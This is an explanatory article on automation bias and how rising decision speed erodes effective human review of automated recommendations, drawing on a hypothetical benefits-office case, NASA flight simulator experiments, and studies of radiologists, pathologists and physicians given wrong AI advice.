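# Automation bias, decision speed and the loss of effective human review

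## What human review of automated recommendations is meant to do

Many institutions let software propose a decision and require a person to approve it before it takes effect. Benefits agencies do this with payments, hospitals with diagnoses, insurers with claims and armies with targets. The reviewer's job is to catch wrong proposals. Studies, first in aviation and later in medicine and public administration, have found that reviewers often go along with the software when it is wrong. When the software produces proposals faster, reviewers have less time to find the mistakes.

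In an invented case, a benefits officer receives a proposal to stop a man's housing payment. Software that compares claims with payroll records generated the proposal after matching him to a job paying $2,900 a month. The proposal is an *automated recommendation*, a software output that a person must approve, change or reject. Her screen shows the claimant's name, the proposed action, a confidence score of 94% and an "Approve" button. She presses the button, but the payroll record belongs to another man with the same name.

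A reviewer who acts on a wrong recommendation makes a *commission error*. If the system fails to flag a claimant who has been underpaid since his rent rose in March, and she passes over him for that reason, she makes an *omission error*. Both can come from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to rely on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, uses the standard academic definition from Mosier and colleagues, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with prescribing software, found both kinds of error. Correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed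 28.7% more errors than they did without software.

*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been reliable. After two hundred good matches in a row, the officer may stop opening the payroll record, especially if she is also answering phone calls. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found complacency in experts as well as novices when people had several tasks at once.

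Last year her office received 90 recommendations a day. Since a software upgrade it has received 600, with the same staff. This is *decision acceleration*, a rise in the speed or number of recommendations that shortens the time a person has for each. The agency can still report that an officer reviewed every case, but hers is a *nominal review* if it has little chance of changing a wrong outcome. An *effective review* detects and stops a substantial share of wrong recommendations. (Statutes have their own tests of whether a human was really involved.) The *override rate*, the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject, helps tell the two apart only when someone also knows how often the recommendations are wrong.

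### Facts, authority and proportionality

The officer has to settle three questions before she approves. The first is whether the facts are right: whether the claimant is the man in the payroll record, whether he earned the money in the month in question, and whether he had already reported it.

Another question is whether the agency has an *authority basis*, meaning the legal power to act and the facts that power requires. Suppose the agency may stop a payment only after it has sent written notice and waited fourteen days for a reply. If it hasn't sent the notice, it has no power to stop the payment today, however certain the earnings are. The rules also determine which facts matter. If the law counts income in the month a person receives it, for example, an accurate annual figure proves very little.

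The reviewer must also ask whether the action is proportionate. If a claimant under-reported his earnings by $60 and has two children at home, stopping his payments entirely may be lawful but still a bad decision. The agency could instead reduce the payments, recover the money in instalments or ask for a payslip.

The confidence score helps with the facts at most. Here, 94% is the estimated probability that the payroll record and the claim belong to the same person. If someone has tested the score against real outcomes, it means that about 94 of every 100 matches with that score are genuine. This frequency describes similar cases and adds no new evidence about this one. Even a score of 100% would not show whether notice went out or whether stopping the whole payment is reasonable, because neither entered the calculation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator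 for EU institutions, recommends in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that systems display confidence scores so that operators can judge reliability. This seems sensible if the scores are accurate, but language models often misstate their confidence, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government.

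An agency could also have software test the legal conditions. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, envisions a language model that compares each food-assistance case with the state's written policy instructions. That would catch some unlawful decisions, but only where the instructions are sound. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automated software security, argues more generally that a tool can test something against a stated rule but cannot determine whether the rule is the right one.

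### What the reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and name four conditions a person must meet to achieve it: causal power (being able to take some action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (knowing enough to see the risk and choose that action), self-control (being able to pay attention and follow through) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). To meet these conditions, a benefits officer needs time, independent information, competence, the power to refuse a recommendation and freedom from punishment for refusing.

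Time is the first requirement because most of the others depend on it. Opening the payroll record, comparing dates of birth, looking for the notice letter and calling the employer might take twenty minutes. Sterz and colleagues point out that severe time pressure can also remove the reviewer's causal power, if the chance to override passes before the reviewer can act.

Reviewers need information from a source other than the recommendation. An officer who sees only the system's summary can check only whether it is internally consistent. Access to the full file does not guarantee her independence, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes as eroding as people read a machine's output and adopt its assumptions.

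Competence here means knowing benefits law as well as payroll data. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they consider someone who knows what to do and can do it already competent. The EDPS lists expertise separately, which is more useful to an agency deciding whom to hire and train.

Reviewers must be able to refuse a recommendation in practice. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. A working control can also be too much trouble to use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment on AI-assisted annotation in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Refusing also takes extra effort when a reviewer can approve with one click but has to fill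 in a written form to refuse.

Employers can undermine human review by punishing staff who reject recommendations or by rewarding speed. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined their level of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had heavy workloads and insufficient training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, performance targets favoured the volume of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

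A duty to give reasons may make an officer more careful. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides a recommendation, she may approve recommendations she doubts because she cannot yet prove they are wrong.

### The arithmetic of review

Even a reviewer who has all of this can check only so many cases. Suppose a share *e* of recommendations is wrong, reviewers properly check a share *c*, and a proper check finds a share *d* of the errors among the cases checked. The error rate that remains is

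*e*(1 − *cd*).

The officer's agency receives 600 recommendations a day. Its five reviewers each have six hours, or 30 hours in total, which leaves 3 minutes per recommendation. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, they can complete 90 a day, so *c*, the share properly checked, is 15%. Suppose 4% of the recommendations are wrong, or 24 a day, and *d*, the chance that a proper check catches an error, is 0.75. The reviewers then catch 24 × 0.15 × 0.75 = 2.7 errors a day. The other 21.3 go through, and the error rate falls from 4% to 3.55%. Properly checking every case would take 200 hours a day. At last year's volume of 90 a day, the same reviewers could have checked every case and caught 75% of the errors.

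The agency could instead review every case for three minutes. This would catch more errors only if a three-minute review finds more than 11.25% of them (0.15 × 0.75). It might do so for errors visible on the screen, such as mismatched birth dates, but it would not reveal that a notice letter is missing from another database. In practice, *d* varies with the question being reviewed. For example, a check confined to payroll data finds none of the recommendations that are factually right but legally unfounded.

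In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about institutions that receive large numbers of AI-written submissions, Naito (2026) expresses the limit on human review as an inequality. The number of items *V* multiplied by the time each one needs, *L*, must not exceed the available reviewer time *C*. If it does, the coverage ratio *C*/(*VL*) falls below one (it is 0.15 in the paper's example), and either some items go unreviewed or reviewers examine each less thoroughly. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent with it. When a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, which are less valid on average.

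Hiring more reviewers delays overload by less than one might expect. If the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling reviewer capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. Naito has in mind patent offices and journals, where outsiders decide how much work arrives. A benefits agency controls how many recommendations its system issues, so it can also issue fewer.

The formula leaves out a second kind of mistake, rejecting a correct recommendation. Of the 90 cases checked each day, about 86 are correct. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of those, they overturn 4.3 good recommendations while catching 2.7 bad ones. The two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious, since a wrongly stopped payment can leave a household without rent money, while a wrongly continued one costs the agency a sum it may recover. But the wrong rejections raise the override rate from 0.45% to about 1.2% even though they make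 the review worse.

An override rate alone shows little about how well reviewers catch errors. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Overriding the other 5% would be excellent if those were exactly the assessments that were wrong, but poor if 20% were wrong. Telling these cases apart requires establishing the right answers independently, and Reid and colleagues recommend inserting known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

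### Choosing which cases to check

The example also assumes that reviewers pick their 90 cases at random. If they can pick the riskiest ones, the number of errors they catch depends on the share of all errors that falls among those cases. Suppose a risk score puts 45% of the wrong recommendations into the 15% of cases that get a proper check. The reviewers then catch 8.1 errors a day, three times as many as with random selection, in the same hours.

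Chohlas-Wood examined how to choose which cases to recheck in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, where states lack the staff to recheck every case before paying. In one state's trial, experienced caseworkers took under 5 minutes to check income alone and about 7.5 minutes to do a broader check. The state projected that three simple rules for selecting cases would cut its payment error rate by about a quarter.

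A risk score indicates how likely a case is to contain an error, but not where the error is. Chohlas-Wood simulated combining risk scores with AI flags that point to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. Among the 25 jurisdictions where both the combination and risk scores alone brought errors below the federal penalty threshold, review by risk score alone cost about seven times as much at the median. It cost three times as much even when the simulated score identified every faulty case perfectly, because reviewers still had to search each case for the fault. These ratios assume that an ordinary check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and has a 50% success rate, while checking a flag takes 5 minutes and has an 80% success rate. No state had tested the flags.

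Flags also draw reviewers' attention away from problems the software cannot detect. If an applicant never disclosed a job, and the documents show no trace of the income from it, the software raises no flag, and a reviewer who checks only flags will make an omission error every time. Some random checks are therefore worth keeping, even though they catch fewer errors per hour.

### Anchoring, justified trust and the refusal of good advice

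Anchoring, the pull of early information on a later judgement, can also draw a person towards a machine's recommendation, so agreement is not always automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, measures the two separately. It counts automation bias when a person who first judged correctly switches to wrong advice. A common measure of anchoring is the weight of advice, (*F* − *I*)/(*A* − *I*), where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final answer. If the officer first puts an overpayment at $400, the system proposes $1,000 and she settles on $700, the weight is 0.5. That can be a reasonable response to good independent advice. But if the true figure was $400, her decision is wrong, even though it counts as an override because she changed the recommendation.

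Trust is justified when it matches how reliable the system is. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls this appropriate reliance, and it requires someone to have measured that reliability. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for how many independent audits of the same kind of task must find no error before skipping review is defensible. The number is three divided by the highest acceptable error rate, so an agency that could tolerate one wrongly stopped payment in 200 would need about 600 clean audits, or 200 hours of proper checking. The same paper also tested a language model as the reviewer. When the model overrated the drafter whose work it was reviewing, it checked less, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

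An automated system's good record can make people check its recommendations less carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military decision-making, cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes as distrust of an algorithm despite evidence that it performs better. False alarms often cause it. An officer who remembers the man with the wrong payroll record may start rejecting every match, including the correct ones, and some claimants will then keep receiving money that the agency later asks them to repay.

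## Flight simulator experiments on following automated advice

In a flight simulator, experimenters can plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it, whereas an office that approves thousands of recommendations seldom finds out which were wrong. Psychologists working with NASA ran such experiments in the 1990s, when many airliners already had "glass cockpits", in which computers show the state of the plane on screens and alert the crew to faults.

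### The false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), had glass-cockpit pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes missed a problem or reported one that did not exist. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the engine indication and crew alerting system, which monitors the engines and displays warnings, falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators that would show a real fire.

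Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they answered in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message is not enough by itself to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers count against the defence that a real fire is dangerous enough to justify a hasty shutdown.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for institutions that ask reviewers to confirm that they looked at the evidence, because a reviewer can sign such a statement honestly and still be mistaken.

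Every pilot had the alerting system, so the false fire test did not measure how many would have shut the engine down without it. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that compared equipment, in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the fault automatically.

### Students with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made a fuller comparison in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), with 80 undergraduates and a much simpler simulator. Skitka describes the design in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which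 action to take. The others had only the map and the gauges.

The session had eight flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds each, with 100 events in all, or one every 40 seconds on average. A gauge in the red zone went back to normal after 10 seconds if nobody responded. The aid gave no prompt at six events and a wrong prompt at six others. The experimenters warned the students who had the aid that it could fail in both ways, and told them that the map and gauges were always right. Everything the students needed was on the same screen, and they could usually reject a wrong prompt just by not pressing the button.

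| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong prompts followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | no prompts |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong prompts, and 23% followed every one. Students without the aid, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed almost no events, so boredom alone is unlikely to explain why the aided students missed them.

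The students with the aid still did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the students without it on the ordinary events, and about 6 fewer on the twelve where it went wrong. At those rates, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had gone wrong on more than about a fifth of the events, assuming that people kept following it as readily. This calculation counts every event equally, but in a real aircraft missing a fire is far worse than reporting a position late.

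The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct. The true figure was 94% for both.

### Why people followed the prompts

The simplest explanation is that people follow the aid to save mental effort. Pressing the button when prompted is easier than looking at the gauge first, and Skitka and her co-authors write that most people "will take the road of least cognitive effort". This explanation doesn't establish whether people who follow a wrong prompt fail to look at the other evidence or look at it and dismiss it.

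To separate the two, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to turn off 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students who were given both readings showed no general preference for the computer. Most followed whichever source was more reliable. The students in the simulator had therefore probably not looked at the gauges. But answering a written question is very different from monitoring a busy screen, so this result cannot rule out that people under pressure also discount what they see.

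In two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, people showed a different bias. They leaned towards a source that called for action over one that implied nothing was wrong. In the nuclear scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and −0.38 when the gauges did. Since the simulator's wrong prompts always called for action, some of the 65% may reflect a preference for acting rather than for computers. The same preference may partly explain the responses to the false engine fire.

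People may also treat the machine as an authority that knows better than they do. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate followed more wrong prompts (a correlation of 0.59). But the group as a whole underrated the aid, which does not fit this explanation well. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt may be the cause instead. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has missed something, rather than that the computer is wrong, and so defer to it even if he does not think highly of it.

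Another proposed cause is shared responsibility. People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing, and they may treat the aid as a member of the group. Of the attitudes Skitka measured, agreement that the aid let the student "off-load responsibility" correlated most strongly with following wrong prompts (0.66). But the students answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

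Pairs did no better than individuals when Skitka's group tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the screen and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong prompts. Telling participants to verify every prompt did not help significantly either, but training them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong prompts they followed. A second approver who is busy with other work and sees the same recommendation may therefore add very little.

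The evidence on accountability is mixed. In the study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. In a later experiment with students, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced errors by holding people accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. The effect probably also depends on what people are accountable for, since a caseworker who must account for the number of cases closed has no new reason to check them.

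The last explanation is that people with a reliable aid move their attention to something else. The student experiment only partly supports this. If the aided students had shifted their effort from the gauges to the joystick, they should have kept the symbol closer to the target than the unaided group did. The two groups did not differ significantly on this, and the aided students found the work just as hard.

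### The attention account

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap. Researchers had studied complacency mostly in people monitoring automated systems, and automation bias mostly in people using decision aids. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both mainly to people giving too little attention to the information that would show the automation to be wrong.

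In their model, the person's attitude to technology, a consistently reliable system and a heavy workload all make this more likely. The person then samples the original data less often, which does harm only when the system fails. Because the system is usually right, most hours pass without incident, and each one makes the next check seem less necessary. If the person notices a failure, they trust the system less and resume some of the checking.

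Skitka concluded that people did not check, but attention can also fail when they do. Someone may look at a gauge that contradicts the alert without taking in what it shows, much as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and pull out anyway. A record that a reviewer opened a file is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer considered its contents.

Attributing wrong approvals to failures of attention may explain too much. If such failures include both not looking and looking without noticing the problem, almost any wrong approval fits. The explanation also does not settle whether checking less was a mistake, since a person who has watched a system succeed a thousand times has some reason to check it less.

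### When a check is worth its cost

An economist would ask whether the check is worth making. Let *e* again be the share of recommendations that are wrong and *d* the chance that a check catches an error. If *L* is the loss from an error and *k* the cost of a check, checking an item pays when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose a check always finds the error (*d* = 1), an error does 100 units of harm, and the time a check takes is worth 2 units. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, a check prevents 10 units of harm on average, so it is well worth making. If 1% are wrong, it prevents only 1 unit, less than the time is worth, and the reviewer does better to approve the item unread. The break-even error rate is 2%. On this view, some of what psychologists call bias is a sensible use of limited time.

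The calculation changes when someone else bears most of the loss. Suppose the error rate is 10%, and only 5 of the 100 lost through each error falls on the reviewer, as embarrassment or a complaint to answer, while the claimant bears the rest. A check then saves the reviewer 0.5 on average but still costs her 2. Checking 1,000 items would cost her 2,000 and prevent losses of 10,000, of which only 500 would have been hers. If she considers only her own interests, she approves them all, and claimants lose 9,500. She would start checking only if more than 40% of the recommendations were wrong.

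The students were in a similar position. About 6% of the aid's prompts were wrong and checking one took only a glance, but the glance interrupted the joystick task, and a mistake did no damage outside the laboratory. This explains the pilots' behavior less well, because their questionnaire answers show that they considered the other indicators worth consulting.

Even a reviewer who bears the whole loss needs to know the error rate, *e*, and she learns it mainly by checking. If she stops checking because only 1% of recommendations are wrong, and a software update then raises the figure to 10%, she may go on approving everything because she no longer sees the errors. The burden of a check, *k*, includes the other work that has to wait, so it rises as the queue grows. Speeding up decisions can therefore make a conscientious reviewer check less often even if the software is no more accurate.

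### Bainbridge's irony

The formula also treats *d*, the reviewer's ability to find an error, as given. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation itself weakens this ability. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operators to monitor the system and take over when it failed.

Both jobs depend on skills that the operators no longer practise. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be out of practice at manual control when it is time to take over. Operators also lose knowledge of the process, because people build that knowledge by acting and seeing what follows. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine work. Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person can watch for rare faults for only about half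 an hour on a display where very little happens. If the designers chose the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time.

The first operators of an automated plant can rely on skills they learned by running it manually, but their successors never had that practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may require the greatest spending on operator training.

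Later evidence from aviation supports part of this. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reports a study suggesting that heavy reliance on cockpit automation can weaken a pilot's ability to think through unexpected situations. Studies of endoscopists raise a similar concern. The equivalent in a benefits office would be an officer who has approved matches for five years and never had to work out from the documents whether a claimant was entitled to payment. Even with twenty minutes for a case, she might not know what to look for.

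### What simulators leave out

Some features of these experiments probably exaggerate the problem. The students took part for course credit and could not hurt anyone. Pilots in a simulator know they are not in danger. The aid also pushed people to act, which many office recommendations do not do.

Other features made the simulator task easier than real work. The students met twelve failures in little more than an hour, whereas a reviewer may go weeks without seeing one, and according to the attention account, a long run without failures makes people less watchful. The students' gauges were always right and could be read in a second, but the benefits officer has a payroll record that may be wrong and a notice letter in another database. The students also had no manager counting how many prompts they refused. So the 65% is not an estimate of how often officials or doctors follow wrong advice.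 The experiments do show that people can follow wrong advice even when they have the correct information in front of them, know that the aid makes mistakes and are free to refuse.

### What newer studies of AI change

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. Eleven were in healthcare, and the rest included finance, national security, hiring and public administration. The most common measure was agreement with wrong AI advice. This measure is looser than the comparison in the student experiment because it can include people who would have made the same mistake alone.

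Newer work weakens the idea that people defer because they are trusting by nature. An influential 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues had named a general disposition to trust as the main reason. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, people followed advice labelled as coming from an AI even when it contradicted the information they had about the situation. People who were more trusting in that particular situation followed the advice more, but people with a more trusting disposition followed it less. Other researchers still find that disposition matters indirectly. Duan and colleagues (2024) found that people carry trust over from one AI system to the next, which they rarely do with human colleagues. If an office replaces a good system with a worse one, its staff might therefore trust the new system as much as the old one.

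Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid its advice, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew a great deal came closest to relying on it the right amount. According to Romeo and Conti, expertise in the task itself protects people more consistently, but experts still follow wrong advice. Goddard and colleagues had listed confidence as protective, but the evidence on it is mixed.

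Lyell and Coiera, in a 2017 review that Romeo and Conti draw on, found automation bias even in people with a single task. The attention account, which attributed the bias to competition between the several tasks in the simulators, therefore needs some adjusting too. The difficulty of verifying the output mattered more. A reviewer with nothing else to do can still defer if a proper check means reconstructing the whole decision. Some experiments, including work by Selten and colleagues (2023), found no automation bias. People in those experiments mostly accepted the advice that agreed with what they already thought.

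In a study of hiring by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), the result on responsibility was similar to the one with the pilots. Stressing people's responsibility for the decision made no significant difference to how much they verified. Telling them that the AI might be wrong made them verify more, and those who verified more decided more accurately.

There is more direct evidence now than in the 1990s that decision speed affects how people follow automated advice. Cao and colleagues (2023) varied how long people could study a problem before seeing the AI's suggestion, and how long they then had to decide. People followed the suggestion more closely when they had less time to decide, while more time beforehand made them trust their own judgement. They resisted the suggestion better on spatial reasoning problems, which they could work through logically, even when they had to hurry.

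## Doctors reading images with computer advice

A radiologist who checks an AI's reading of a scan has some advantages over the benefits officer. Most of the evidence is on her screen, she trained for years to judge it, and she can usually disagree without asking anyone. Even so, doctors in some experiments follow wrong advice, and in others they underuse good advice.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

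*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on AI advice in breast imaging. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

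| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms for which the computer gave wrong advice. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

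All the radiologists had suggestions throughout, so the table cannot show how they would have rated the same mammograms alone. For instance, if the inexperienced group would have rated 65% correctly without help, right suggestions raised that by about 15 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 45. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The researchers also chose the 30% error rate, and radiologists who used such an unreliable tool for months would probably notice its errors.

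*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine doctors read 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scans unremarkable 23.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% when they read the same scans alone. Among moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% with the AI, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so the study is weak evidence that experience can remove the effect entirely.

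Experienced readers may be better at dismissing an AI's false alarm than at noticing what it missed. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the full study published in July 2026, gives the results. The readers made more omission errors on the 14 cancers that the AI missed, and their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. On 14 healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%.

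The false alarms did less harm, perhaps because a reader can inspect a marked spot and reject it, but has no particular spot to inspect when the AI marks nothing. The readers may also have become less willing to call women back in the second round, which would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity whatever the AI did. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in ordinary screening, where most women are healthy.

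The flight simulator studies left open whether people look at the contrary evidence at all, and the eye tracking gives some evidence on this. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the AI and 0.47 when working alone, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences seem too small to explain why the readers missed so many more cancers with the AI. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless, although an average over a whole case can hide a larger change at the spot that mattered. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls following a machine without consulting contrary evidence "weak" automation bias, and following it despite knowing of such evidence "strong". Readers who looked at a cancer and decided it was harmless fit neither definition well,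 because they saw the evidence but did not recognise it as evidence.

The AI did not always save time either. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

### How often pathologists abandon a correct answer

Rosbach and colleagues, whose measures of automation bias and anchoring appeared earlier, recorded each doctor's judgement before they saw any advice. In the study, 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the AI's advice. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

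These estimates affect treatment because one common DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells to work reliably. If a pathologist estimates that a sample is above this threshold when it is below, the test may miss a mutation. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, a participant crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. In 29 cases this corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The reported automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 cases as a share of all 560 estimates, including the many where the AI was right or the participant had been wrong from the start. Participants who were initially correct and then received wrong advice therefore switched to the wrong answer more than 7% of the time. But no participant did the second round without AI, so some of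 the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency. A pathologist who says 24% one week might say 27% two weeks later without any advice.

Anchoring can also shift an estimate without carrying it across the threshold. To measure this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts the final estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI's figure:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

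The full model also has a constant and an adjustment for each participant. By this rough formula, a pathologist who first said 20% and then saw the AI propose 40% would end up at about 29%. If the true figure was 20%, she would have moved to the wrong side of the 25% threshold without fully accepting the advice. A move from 30% to 40% would count as anchoring but not as automation bias, since both figures are above the threshold.

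The 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. A second look at the image would tend to bring an estimate closer to the truth even without advice, and the AI's figure is often close to the truth too. The model cannot separate the effect of the second look from the effect of the advice.

Time pressure did not change how often participants abandoned a correct answer, which happened in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. But they relied on the AI more when hurried. Its weight in the model rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. When participants abandoned a correct answer, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and widely scattered errors, this difference could be due to chance.

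A countdown also poorly imitates the time pressure of a busy laboratory. Pathologists usually make this estimate at a glance, so ten seconds may not have felt very short. In practice, the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, and working through a long queue can tire them in a way that 20 images cannot.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Those who had been confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it less, but the effect was smaller. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI, however, relied on it more. A hospital should therefore be careful about treating a doctor's confidence in a final answer as a sign that she checked it, since the AI's agreement may have made her confident.

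### Written cases and chatbot advice

Doctors have more to check when the advice is a written argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, or 12.5 minutes per case. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. The researchers offered half of them error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

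Physicians who received the error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Half the cases in the second group still came with sound advice, so the errors probably lowered scores more in the affected cases than the averages show.

No group worked without AI, so some of the gap may reflect good advice that the second group did not get, as in the mammography experiment. There was also no untrained group, so the course may have made the physicians more careful, but not careful enough. Because the patients were fictional, the physicians could not examine them again or order a test and wait for the result.

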